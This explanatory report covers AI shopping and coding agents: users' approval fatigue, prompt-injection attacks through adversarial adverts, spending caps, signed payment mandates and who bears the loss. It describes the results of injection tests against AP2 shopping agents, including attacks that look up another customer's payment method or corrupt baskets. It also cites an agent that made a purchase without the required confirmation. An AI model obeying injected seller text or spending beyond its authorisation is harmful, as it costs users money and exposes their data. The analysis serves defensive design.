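People ignored security prompts long before AI agents existed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) examined more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. Warning design probably matters, although the two browsers may also have had different kinds of users.

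The largest recent experiment involves coding agents, which ask permission to run commands on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are safe, so that rate is not alarming in itself. To test how users respond to a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

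Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the few commands that the check flagged as uncertain might have done better, because fewer prompts would have been less tiring.

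Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they had less reason to look than someone about to spend $240 of her own money.

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is more encouraging for shoppers, because a purchase seems closer to a plan than to a command. It comes up less often, and most people can understand what it means. ChatGPT Wallet asks once per purchase, whereas a programmer may face hundreds of prompts in a day.

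Smaller studies help explain why people approve so readily:

- In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said that they chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away.
- *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue and the pressure to deliver work, and not from growing trust in the agent.
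- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. Some reports involved both.

These studies mostly concern people who did not look, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people who did. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes made a mistake that was not obvious. The researchers tracked their eye movements and clicks. Participants often missed the hidden mistakes while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed them. Some saw evidence of the mistake and misread it. Similarly, in outcome B, a user could examine the confirmation screen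 for a full minute and still approve the bad speaker.

The study closest to shopping is *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, in which people supervised web agents on manipulative sites. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. Supervision can therefore help, at least when the trick is visible on the page. But participants focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. They also found it tiring to follow the agent's written plan and its actions at once, and felt less in control.

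People also rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them, according to a 2026 study by Li and colleagues cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

Even a careful user would have little practice at spotting a bad purchase. In the earlier illustration, about 14 attacks succeeded per million shopping tasks. If every task ended in a confirmation prompt, roughly one prompt in 71,000 would be for a bad purchase. Someone who bought one thing a day would see such a prompt about once in 200 years. The true rate is unknown, but if it is near this low, users will learn from experience that approving is always fine.

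Automated checks don't get tired, and they have done fairly well against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each on coding agents, including in some tasks that required a browser. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automated check switched on. But only about 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test is weak evidence of how much the check contributed. The effect was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose failure rate fell from 19% with full access to about 6% with OpenAI's own automatic review. The test left out the safeguards that both companies build into their browser extensions.

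### How approval can move the loss to the user

Approval is evidence that the user authorised the payment. This matters most in the EU, where that evidence may decide whether she gets a refund. American law probably treats both speaker purchases as authorised with or without approval. But if an attack made her agent click the wrong button and she then approved the purchase with her fingerprint, approval could much weaken her argument that the attacker initiated the payment.

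Link, a digital wallet owned by Stripe, uses approval to divide up losses from purchases made by AI agents. Its terms make users responsible for the transactions of any agent they connect. Link may refund up to $500 if a charge went through without the user's biometric approval, but it will not consider a refund merely because the agent chose a different product, merchant or option than the user intended.

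Under these rules, the user in outcome A might get her $240 back if Link charged her without asking, but probably won't if she approved the charge without reading it. Link tells users to contact the agent's provider about an agent's errors, and the provider's terms may well make the user responsible too. Link's terms are only one company's, and they do not remove her legal rights. Link acknowledges that she can still dispute the charge with her bank.

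Card networks also care about what the customer intended. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said the company would ask whether the customer really intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the purchase correctly, as it does for purchases made without an agent. He thought the rules might have to change for cases where both had done their part but something went wrong in between (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*). Outcome A fits that description if there is no confirmation step, but once the user has approved $240, it looks like an ordinary intended purchase.

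Approval also weakens the user's claim against the agent provider, because the user formally made the final decision even if the provider's mistake led to it. This gives providers a bad incentive to use vague confirmation prompts, which are easy to add and might protect the provider in court even if they rarely protect anyone from an advert.

Courts and regulators do not have to treat every tap on a screen as informed consent, which was the issue in the FTC's case against Amazon over children's purchases. A user who approved a screen showing $95 has not agreed to pay $240, and one who tapped "allow" on a prompt with no price has a decent argument that she hasn't either. But if the screen clearly showed $240, it is fair to expect the user to have read it.

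### What approval is still good for

Even an imperfect confirmation step limits how much an attacker can take. If the payment system ties each approval to one purchase, a misdirected agent cannot buy 20 speakers while its user is asleep. The attacker needs a user's approval for every purchase, and some users will notice that something is wrong.

This matters most when one advert reaches many users. If each user independently has a probability *d* of noticing a bad purchase, the probability that at least one of *n* users notices is

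1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

At the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's experiment, the chance that at least one of the first 20 users will refuse is about 95%. At the 5% rate for tired testers, reaching the same probability takes about 60 users. The provider could then block the advert for everyone else, but only if users can easily report a suspicious purchase and somebody reads the reports. The calculation also assumes that the problem is visible on the screen, so it applies only to outcome A, not outcome B.

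Approval also creates a record that can help the user. If the confirmation screen in outcome B described a waterproof speaker, the record supports her complaint that the speaker did not match its description. Constantin reports that ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item. Google Wallet now has a page listing everything Gemini has bought for a user, as Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) report in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*. This list cannot prevent a purchase, but a user who checks it promptly has a better chance of cancelling an order or disputing it before the deadline.

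The main objection to asking every time is that it defeats the purpose of having an agent. Wagman calls an agent that needs approval for each purchase "a faster checkout button", and thinks the safeguard won't last and shouldn't. That seems too dismissive, because searching and comparing usually take much longer than approving. It is worth spending a few seconds to check a $5,000 holiday. The objection is stronger for someone whose agent reorders milk and washing powder every week.

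The companies also expect users to approve individual purchases less often over time. Forestell predicted that people would approve most purchases at first, but that after perhaps a thousand approvals the agent would ask whether to stop checking. OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits that they set (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Uneventful approvals show that the user has rarely met an adversarial advert, but they don't show that her agent would resist one, so even a thousand would be a poor reason to stop checking.

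It would make more sense to ask less often and choose the moments better. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, and that irreversible actions should get stronger warnings or a second confirmation. An agent shopping for someone in the EU or the UK would then rarely interrupt her over goods she can return within 14 days, but would clearly ask her to confirm a non-refundable flight. It would also ask before giving a stranger her phone number, since she can't undo that.

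## What do spending limits, restricted permissions and signed mandates add?

An action limit is a restriction enforced by software outside the AI model, such as a cap on how much the agent can spend. Unlike a confirmation step, it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. A $100 cap would stop outcome A even if the advert had completely misled the agent and the user was asleep. It would not stop outcome B, because the nearly worthless speaker costs $95, or outcome C, where the agent pays nothing.

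A signed mandate is a cryptographically signed record of what the user authorised the agent to buy. Shops and payment companies can use it to check the user's limits for themselves, and it can serve as evidence in a dispute. But it doesn't record why the agent chose one product over another, so it can't show whether an advert influenced the choice.

### Why a limit still holds when the model fails

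A model chooses its next action by reading, so anything it reads may affect the choice. A spending limit is ordinary program code that compares a few values. For a payment of amount *p* to merchant *m* at time *t*, a typical rule would be:

Approve only if *p* ≤ *L*, *m* ∈ *M* and *t* < *T*

*L* is the most the agent may spend, *M* is the list of permitted merchants and *T* is when the permission expires. The advert can get the agent to request a $240 payment, but the advert's text is not part of the rule, so the request still fails because it exceeds the $100 limit.

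Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. The protocol is therefore designed to limit how much a misled agent can cost its user.

A spending limit works only if the agent cannot change it, which it could do if it is logged in to the account where the user sets the limit. The limit must be checked against a price from the merchant or the card network, because a misled agent may report the wrong one. Every payment the agent can make with the user's money must go through this check, including payments with a card she has saved with a shop.

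Somebody also has to turn "at most $100" into a limit that software can enforce. If the agent does this, it should do so before opening any web page, so that no advert can affect the limit.

### Which limits stop which outcomes

Some of these limits are already available. In September 2026, Mastercard launched a virtual card that people can give to an agent, with optional limits on spending and retailers (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). Other limits belong in the browser or the agent's harness. The table shows how each would affect the speaker example.

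| Limit | A: $240 speaker | B: bad $95 speaker | C: leaked details | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 cap on the task | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Purchases slightly over the cap |
| One purchase per task | Prevents repeats | Prevents repeats | No effect | Orders split between shops |
| Approved merchants | Stops it if the shop is not on the list | Stops most unknown sellers | No effect | Good shops she hasn't heard of |
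| Approved types of merchant | No effect | No effect | No effect | Shops with an unexpected classification |
| Single-use payment token | Prevents further charges | Prevents further charges | No effect | Subscriptions and some split deliveries |
| Permitted sites | Stops it if the shop's site is not on the list | Stops most unknown sellers | Stops it if the advertiser's site is not on the list | Open-ended searching |
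| Browsing without logged-in accounts | Leaves no saved card to charge | Little effect | Leaves few details to give away | Member prices and order history |
| Removing adverts | Stops it if the filter recognises the advert | Same | Same | Some genuine offers |
| Delay before payment | Gives her time to cancel | Helps only if she investigates | No effect | Speed |

A cap works best when the user sets it for one task. If she lets her agent spend $500 a month on anything, the $240 speaker falls within the limit. But a cap for one task can be inconvenient, since a $96 speaker with $8 delivery would exceed it.

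A list of approved merchants offers some protection in outcome B, because a seller of worthless speakers is unlikely to be on it. But it excludes honest new shops, and an agent is useful partly because it can find shops the user doesn't know. The list may not help much on an online marketplace, because the payment system may receive only the marketplace's name, not the seller's.

Restricting the type of merchant is weaker still. Card networks classify merchants by their main business, so this restriction might stop an agent from buying casino credit when it was supposed to buy a speaker, but it can't stop the agent from buying a bad speaker instead of a good one.

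If a payment token works only once, a dishonest seller cannot charge it again, and a thief who steals it after the purchase cannot use it. A token can also be restricted in other ways, for example to a maximum amount or a single merchant. These limits do not help the agent make a better choice in the first purchase.

The safeguard for outcome C is to limit where the agent can send information. If the browser blocks submissions to sites outside a permitted list, the advertiser's form never receives the user's phone number. An attacker could still try to get the agent to post the number publicly on a permitted site.

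Separating browsing from the user's accounts is more thorough. The agent would search in a fresh browser session that contained no passwords, card details or address. A second session would then order the chosen product without reading any adverts. An advert could still distort the choice, so outcome B remains possible, but the first session would contain little to steal. Visa's tools for agents could support this design, because they let an agent enter a payment token at a shop's guest checkout without logging in to an account.

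Removing adverts before the agent reads the page deals with the cause of all three outcomes. Tests by Wu and colleagues supported this kind of filtering, but the filter has to cover everything the agent takes in, because an advert deleted from the page's text may still be visible in a screenshot. They surveyed 68 open-source web agent projects and found that about two-thirds could give the model a page's structured text and about 40% could give it images, with some doing both.

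A filter can recognise a standard advertising slot fairly easily, as ad blockers already do. A sponsored product in search results is harder to recognise, and a false claim in an ordinary listing isn't an advert, so an advert filter wouldn't catch it. Review sites that depend on advertising might also respond to filtering by blocking agents.

A delay gives people time to notice a mistake. If the provider held every order for an hour and notified the user, she could cancel the $240 speaker before the shop charged her. This would matter most in the United States, where she has no general right to cancel afterwards. If early victims reported an advert within the hour, the provider could also cancel other users' waiting orders that came through it. But an hour's delay is useless when someone needs a taxi immediately, and the last concert ticket may be gone by the time the agent pays.

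*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested two of these limits, a payee list and a spending cap, on recorded attacks against shopping agents built on 27 versions of AI models. Both limits came from one of AP2's sample agents. The payee list rejected all 634 purchases in which the attacker had redirected the payment. A cap at the displayed price of $349 rejected all 534 purchases in which the attacker had raised the charge to $401.35.

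The spending cap allowed all 597 purchases with an unwanted extra item, because the attacker had kept the total unchanged. It blocked 567 purchases of a more expensive product that the attacker was promoting, but only because the cap was set close to the original product's price.

These scores are perfect because $401.35 is always more than $349. That makes them more dependable than an attack success rate, which can change with a new model or a better-written advert. But the cap checks only the price, so it will always miss a bad product priced within the limit.

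### What do a cap and a confirmation step save together?

The following figures are invented. Suppose users give their agents 1,000 tasks, each to buy a speaker for at most $100. An adversarial advert appears in 5% of the tasks and succeeds in 20% of those:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10 bad purchases

Five of the bad purchases are $240 speakers, as in outcome A, and five are worthless $95 speakers, as in outcome B. For simplicity, the full price of each counts as a loss, although users could often return or resell the $240 speakers. The exposure rate is deliberately high. At the earlier illustrative rate of 14 successful attacks per million tasks, 1,000 tasks would usually produce no bad purchases.

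The spending cap blocks every $240 purchase and none of the $95 ones. Suppose users asked to confirm each purchase refuse four of the five $240 speakers, because the price is obviously wrong, but only one of the five $95 ones.

| Safeguard | Bad purchases that go through | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five at $240 and five at $95 | $1,675 |
| $100 cap | Five at $95 | $475 |
| Confirmation step | One at $240 and four at $95 | $620 |
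| Both | Four at $95 | $380 |

With both the cap and the confirmation step, the actual loss is $380, as the last row shows. That is more than twice the loss expected if the two safeguards failed independently. The cap alone leaves 28.4% of the original loss and the confirmation step alone leaves 37.0%, so together they would leave about 10.5%, or $176.

The multiplication is wrong because both safeguards fail on the same purchases. The general rule for the share of the loss that gets past both is

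*S*(both) = *S*(cap) × *S*(confirmation, given that the cap has failed)

The cap fails only on the $95 speakers, and confirmation misses 80% of those, not 37%. The share that gets past both safeguards is therefore 0.284 × 0.80, or about 22.7%, which gives a loss of $380. If users never noticed a bad $95 speaker, adding a confirmation step to the cap would save nothing.

Multiplying the rates of two safeguards can also overestimate the remaining loss. Suppose a list of approved merchants blocks four of the five $95 sellers, but none of the honest shops that sell the $240 speakers. On its own, the list is the weakest of the three safeguards, because it leaves a loss of $1,295. Combined with the cap, it leaves only one bad purchase, worth $95, whereas multiplying the two rates would have predicted a loss of $367.

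A provider that already has a spending cap should look for a second safeguard that catches bad products priced below the cap, even if that safeguard performs poorly by itself. To choose one, the provider needs test results that show which bad purchases each safeguard catches, not just its overall success rate.

Advertisers would also adapt. If they knew most agents had a $100 cap, they could all sell $95 speakers. Ten successful attacks would then cost $950 with the cap alone and $760 with both the cap and the confirmation step. The cap would still help, mainly by making each loss smaller.

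### What AP2 signs, and who checks it

Google published the first version of AP2 in 2025. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026).

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates for each purchase. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Either mandate can be "open", which sets limits for a future purchase, or "closed", which covers one specific basket.

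| | The user is present | The user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent shops | No mandate yet | The user approves and signs open mandates, which set limits and identify the agent's signing key |
| At the checkout | The merchant signs the basket, and the user approves and signs the closed mandates | The merchant signs the basket, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key |
| The merchant checks | That the closed mandate matches the basket it signed | The same, and that the basket meets the user's limits on the purchase |
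| The payment side checks | The signature on the Payment Mandate | The same, and that the payment meets the user's limits |

The payment side includes a "credential provider", such as a digital wallet, which releases the payment details only after its check. The merchant's payment processor then checks that those details are valid for this basket. The user gives her approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that AP2 does not allow an AI model to run. All the checks must also run in conventional code, even at a company that uses AI agents for everything else.

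The mandates are tied to the basket by a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a document. Changing anything in the document changes the hash. If *C* is the basket signed by the merchant and *H* is the hash function, then

Checkout Mandate reference = Payment Mandate reference = *H*(*C*)

If someone changes the price in *C* from $95 to $240 after the user has signed, the new hash of *C* no longer matches the mandates, and the checks fail. A thief also can't use her Payment Mandate to pay for a different basket.

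Suppose the user in the speaker example signs open mandates with a $100 limit and goes to bed. In outcome A, the agent asks to pay $240, and the credential provider refuses to release the payment. In outcome B, the $95 payment passes every check. In outcome C, there is no purchase, so no mandate applies.

This protection works only if somebody fills in the limits. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for users who are present left them empty, and AP2's software treats every purchase as within the limits when the list is empty. The user still sees the basket, but only the confirmation step protects her. The sample agent for users who are away did set a payee list and an amount range.

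Repeat purchases are another weak point. AP2 forbids an agent to sign several overlapping purchases under one open mandate, but payment companies "may" reject the extra ones and are not required to. That leaves much of the responsibility with the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. A user who wants one speaker needs a payment company that enforces a total limit as well as a limit on each purchase.

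### Mastercard, Visa and other payment companies

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work alongside AP2. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passwordless login, says AP2 defines what an agent may do and Verifiable Intent proves what the user approved. The two overlap considerably, since both use signed limits and cover purchases with and without the user present.

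Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) has up to three layers of signatures. The company that provides the user's card details first signs a credential, valid for about a year, that links her to a key on her device. She then uses that key to sign either a specific purchase, with a signature valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. If she has set limits, the agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and that signature is valid for about five minutes.

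A 30-day permission suits someone waiting for a price to fall, but adversarial adverts could also mislead the agent into spending up to the limit at any time in those 30 days. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task.

Verifiable Intent treats amounts, payees and merchants as limits that software can enforce. It treats product names, brands, colours and sizes only as context. In the speaker example, payment companies would enforce the "$100" limit but not the "waterproof" requirement. The user could list the exact products that her agent may buy, but then she would have to choose the speaker herself.

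An internet draft at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, describes how Verifiable Intent divides its limits. The checkout part lists the permitted merchants and products, and the payment part sets limits on amounts, total budgets and recurring payments. Each company receives only the information it needs, so the shop may never see the $100 limit. This stops a dishonest seller from setting his price just below it. But the shop could then honestly say it did not know the limit, which would weaken the user's argument that the agent lacked authority to make the contract.

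Visa focuses on payment tokens and controls within its own network. A Visa executive told PYMNTS in *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar* that a token can belong to one agent and carry its own spending controls. Users can set dollar limits, permitted merchant categories or approval prompts in advance, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. When a user tells the agent to buy something, Visa also checks her identity with a passkey, which relies on her device instead of a password.

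Visa's approach has a practical advantage in that an agent can enter a token into an ordinary checkout form, so the limits work without the shop adopting a new protocol. AP2 requires the merchant to sign the basket and check the mandate. In June 2026, Visa announced that it would connect its tools to OpenAI's agents. Axios reported in *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* that the companies planned to offer spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. Visa was to handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds.

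American Express is building its own developer kit for purchases by agents. It runs its own card network and also issues many of the cards on it, so it could compare a user's instruction with her payment without sending either to another company. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for the card networks, is another source of common rules. Verifiable Intent builds partly on EMVCo's specifications (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*).

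The companies have an incentive to agree on one system, because merchants will not want to support five. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop shared standards for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group responsible. The supporters quoted in the announcement are from technology and payment companies, and none are from consumer groups.

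Few shoppers are ready to use these limits without a confirmation step. Sataua reports a survey, commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, in which only 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy under preset conditions without further approval. Shoppers may be more willing to do so for goods such as washing powder, where taste and fit matter less than they do for clothes.

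### What does a valid mandate prove?

A valid mandate proves that a particular key signed a particular set of limits or basket, and that nobody has changed the record since. This would help the user in outcome A, because her issuer currently has no record of the $100 limit and a Payment Mandate would provide one. A European user who argued that she consented to pay only up to €100 would have a signed document to support her.

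A signature is weaker evidence if it did not come from the user's own device. AP2 also accepts signatures from agent providers if the companies checking the signatures trust those providers. A provider that signs for a user is producing evidence about a purchase that the user may blame it for.

A mandate can also accurately record the wrong instruction, because the agent turns the user's words into limits and might leave out "waterproof" or set the cap at $1,000. AP2 relies on the user to notice such errors when she approves the mandate. Aviv and colleagues make the same point in their list of security requirements. Payment companies can enforce a mandate's limits, but this does not show that the limits match what the user wanted.

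Most importantly, a mandate does not prove that the agent's choice was free from manipulation. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and Zhu, 2026) reports the first published tests of prompt injection against an AP2 shopping agent. The attacks changed the agent's product ranking in every attempt and got it to reveal another customer's data in 20% of attempts. According to Louck and colleagues, these results came from only ten attempts at one task, buying basketball shoes, so the exact rates mean little.

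Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and scored them under five ways of setting up the system. Eight threats scored as high risk in at least one setup. No complete public AP2 system was available, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They concluded that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read before signing. They also found ways to reduce each of the eight risks.

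Louck and colleagues ran the largest test of how sellers' text affects AP2 agents. They used three kinds of attack on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use, or the models that replace them:

- Instructions to look up another customer's payment method succeeded in 90% of 50 scenarios.
- Attempts to corrupt the basket, for example by adding an item or changing a price, succeeded in 56% of 50 scenarios.
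- False claims that made a more expensive product look like the better choice succeeded in 73% of 90 scenarios.

The researchers had improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, starting from success rates of 32% and 14%, so the final rates apply to an attacker who has had time to practise. All the customers were fictional. Google accepted the report about customers' payment methods as a moderate-severity bug and was working on a fix.

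AP2's limits do not cover the first kind of attack, which resembles outcome C, because the agent looks up payment methods before a basket or mandate exists. Corrupted baskets are easier to detect because they differ from what the merchant displayed. Louck and colleagues wrote checks that compare the two, and these caught every type of corruption they tested without rejecting any legitimate purchases.

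The false claims are closest to outcome B. The agent bought a real product at its displayed price, so the documents were consistent. The researchers applied their checks to 68 purchases that the attack had influenced, and all 68 passed. The attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 73% across 17 Google models. It succeeded in 41% of scenarios with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Some models can therefore resist it, but AP2 cannot guarantee which model an agent uses.

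Louck and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm whenever the agent chooses something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets her request. If she has stated a budget, the rule accepts any price within it. The rule would have flagged all 68 purchases. It would also have interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of more expensive products, which were all the ones without a stated budget.

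They argue that stating a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without reducing protection. That seems too optimistic for the speaker example. If a good waterproof speaker costs $60 and an advert steers the agent to a bad one at $95, the user wouldn't get the prompt that might have warned her, because the price is within her $100 budget. The researchers acknowledge that the rule also misses a bad product that is the cheapest on the page.

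In outcome B, a mandate could hurt the user by proving that she authorised a $95 purchase. But the merchant also signs the basket. AP2 treats this signature as protection for the "integrity of the offering", meaning that nobody has altered the offer, though it may still be false. If a dishonest seller signs a basket that falsely describes the speaker as waterproof, the user could use it to support a chargeback for goods that did not match their description.

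### What would activity logs have to add?

Each company involved in a purchase already keeps records, but those records may not be linked. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The provider has the user's instruction, the shop has the order and the payment company has the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

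Luitel proposes giving each task a random reference number, which every company would include in records that nobody could alter undetected. The provider would sign a document linking the number to the user, her agent and the limits she approved. The shop would check those limits before accepting the order. The user would receive a plain summary, for example that her agent had tried to buy the shirt but the shop had blocked the purchase.

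AP2 provides some of this, as its mandates and receipts connect the user's limits to the basket and the payment. But it does not specify how long companies must keep these records, how a user can obtain them or who bears the loss. When Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible for an incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorised purchase by an agent, the company pointed to Verifiable Intent, which records what the user authorised, but did not specify who would pay.

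Even Luitel's full proposal would not show whether an advert misdirected the agent, because it records the instruction, the limits and the actions, but not what the agent read. To record that, the provider would have to save the text and screenshots given to the model, each page's address, and the model's version and settings. It should also save the numbered list of buttons that the agent's software created, because an attack that corrupts this list may leave no other trace.

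With such a log, an investigator could rerun the task many times with and without the advert. Louck and colleagues ran a similar test on an open-source system called uAgents. The agent chose the more expensive product in all 30 runs when the seller's false claim was on the page and in none of the 30 runs without it, which is strong evidence that the claim caused the choice.

Real cases would often be less clear. Let *p*₁ be the share of reruns with the advert in which the agent buys the bad speaker, and *p*₀ the share without it. If the advert never discourages the agent from buying the speaker, the probability that it caused a particular purchase is

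(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If the agent bought the bad speaker in 80% of runs with the advert and 20% without it, the probability that the advert caused the purchase would be 75%. That might satisfy a civil court, which usually asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. But the provider would need to keep the old model available for these runs, because an agent that has since received a security update might no longer make the mistake.

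The provider also has a reason to keep poor records, because a good log may contain evidence that its agent was at fault. One remedy would be to send a hash of each log to an independent company at the time of purchase. The provider could then no longer change the log undetected, though it could still lose it.

Detailed logs create a privacy problem. A record of everything an agent read may include the user's emails and medical appointments, and it would be valuable to a thief. Providers could reduce the risk by encrypting logs and deleting them after a fixed period. But if that period were shorter than the deadline for a chargeback, they could delete evidence the user still needed.

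The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Luitel, it would not expressly require records that connect the different companies involved. The bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. NIST has been working on agents' identity and permissions since February, but its proposed first project covers agents that work inside organisations and leaves consumers' shopping agents for later.

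## Who should bear the loss?

The advertiser ought to pay for a misdirected purchase, but victims can rarely find the advertiser. Of the remaining parties, the agent provider is usually the best one to bear the loss, because it can probably prevent misdirection more cheaply than the others. Making the provider pay would still have costs, particularly for small companies, and someone would have to distinguish misdirection from a bad choice or a false claim.

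Most of the organisations with a published view have money at stake. Companies are now writing the technical standards for agents' purchases. Wagman, who founded the company Integria AI, doubts that these standards will settle who pays, because each company involved wants another to bear the loss.

### Fault, prevention, insurance and delegation

Under a fault rule, whoever was careless pays. This seems fair, but proving carelessness can cost far more than a $95 speaker, and an agent can cause a loss even when no one was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's early web agent Operator, which spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs even though OpenAI had built in a safeguard that should have made it ask first.

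The least-cost avoider is the party that could have prevented a loss most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Making that party pay is meant to reduce future losses, so it may have to pay even if it did nothing blameworthy.

Another approach is to spread losses widely. Losing $240 hurts one user, but spreading that loss over a million purchases costs far less than a cent each. Haykel discusses no-fault schemes, which compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. But if a fund always pays, nobody has much reason to prevent losses unless companies with more claims have to contribute more.

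Users should arguably pay because they chose to delegate, just as an employer benefits from an employee's work and generally has to compensate outsiders for the employee's mistakes. That is a good reason for the user in outcome A to honour her contract with an innocent shop, but a poor reason to deny her a claim against the agent provider, since she cannot train the agent or inspect what it read.

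### Working out who can prevent the loss most cheaply

The *Carroll Towing* formula for negligence treats a precaution as if it prevented every loss. Few do, so a more exact version is

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the probabilities of a loss without it and with it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider's agent makes 10 million purchases a year, adverts misdirect one in 2,000 of them, and the average loss is $120. The expected loss is $600,000 a year. If filtering adverts and checking purchases against users' instructions would cost $200,000 and prevent 70% of the loss, or $420,000, a provider that didn't do this would be negligent under the formula.

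To find the least-cost avoider, one has to compare the parties. For each party *i*, add the cost of its precaution to the loss that would remain:

*T*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ

The least-cost avoider has the lowest total. The figures in the other rows of this table are also invented, except for the cost to users, which assumes ten seconds per purchase at $20 an hour.

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Remaining loss | Total |
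|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | $0 | 0% | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Users | Checking every purchase | $556,000 | 40% | $360,000 | $916,000 |
| Issuers | Blocking unusual payments | $150,000 | 5% | $570,000 | $720,000 |
| Ad platforms | Screening adverts | $300,000 | 60% | $240,000 | $540,000 |
| Provider | Filtering and checking | $200,000 | 70% | $180,000 | $380,000 |

The provider is the least-cost avoider here, but ad platforms would be the better choice if they could do the same screening for $100,000, which would make their total cost $340,000.

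The value of one party's precautions also depends on what the others have done. Screening by ad platforms looks worthwhile on its own, because it costs $300,000 and prevents $360,000 of losses. But once the provider has acted, only $180,000 of losses remain, so the screening would cost more than it could save. A court that judged each company separately might therefore demand too many precautions.

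After the provider takes its precaution, $180,000 of losses remain. Under a fault rule, users would bear them, because the provider has done what the formula requires. If the provider had to pay regardless of fault, it would also have a reason to look for better precautions that no court had thought of.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), an academic paper on access for AI agents, also favours placing responsibility on whoever can best prevent or control a risk. It would hold the provider responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions, breaches the user's privacy or fails to keep required logs. The account holder would be responsible mainly for deliberate misuse and for knowingly overriding required warnings. The provider would therefore pay in outcomes A and C. Liability in outcome B is less certain, because buying a worthless $95 speaker breaks no explicit limit.

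### The user pays unless the agent broke a limit

One possible rule would hold users to whatever they delegated, but not to actions that exceeded the limits they set. It would be fairly easy to apply, since a signed mandate could show whether the agent had exceeded those limits.

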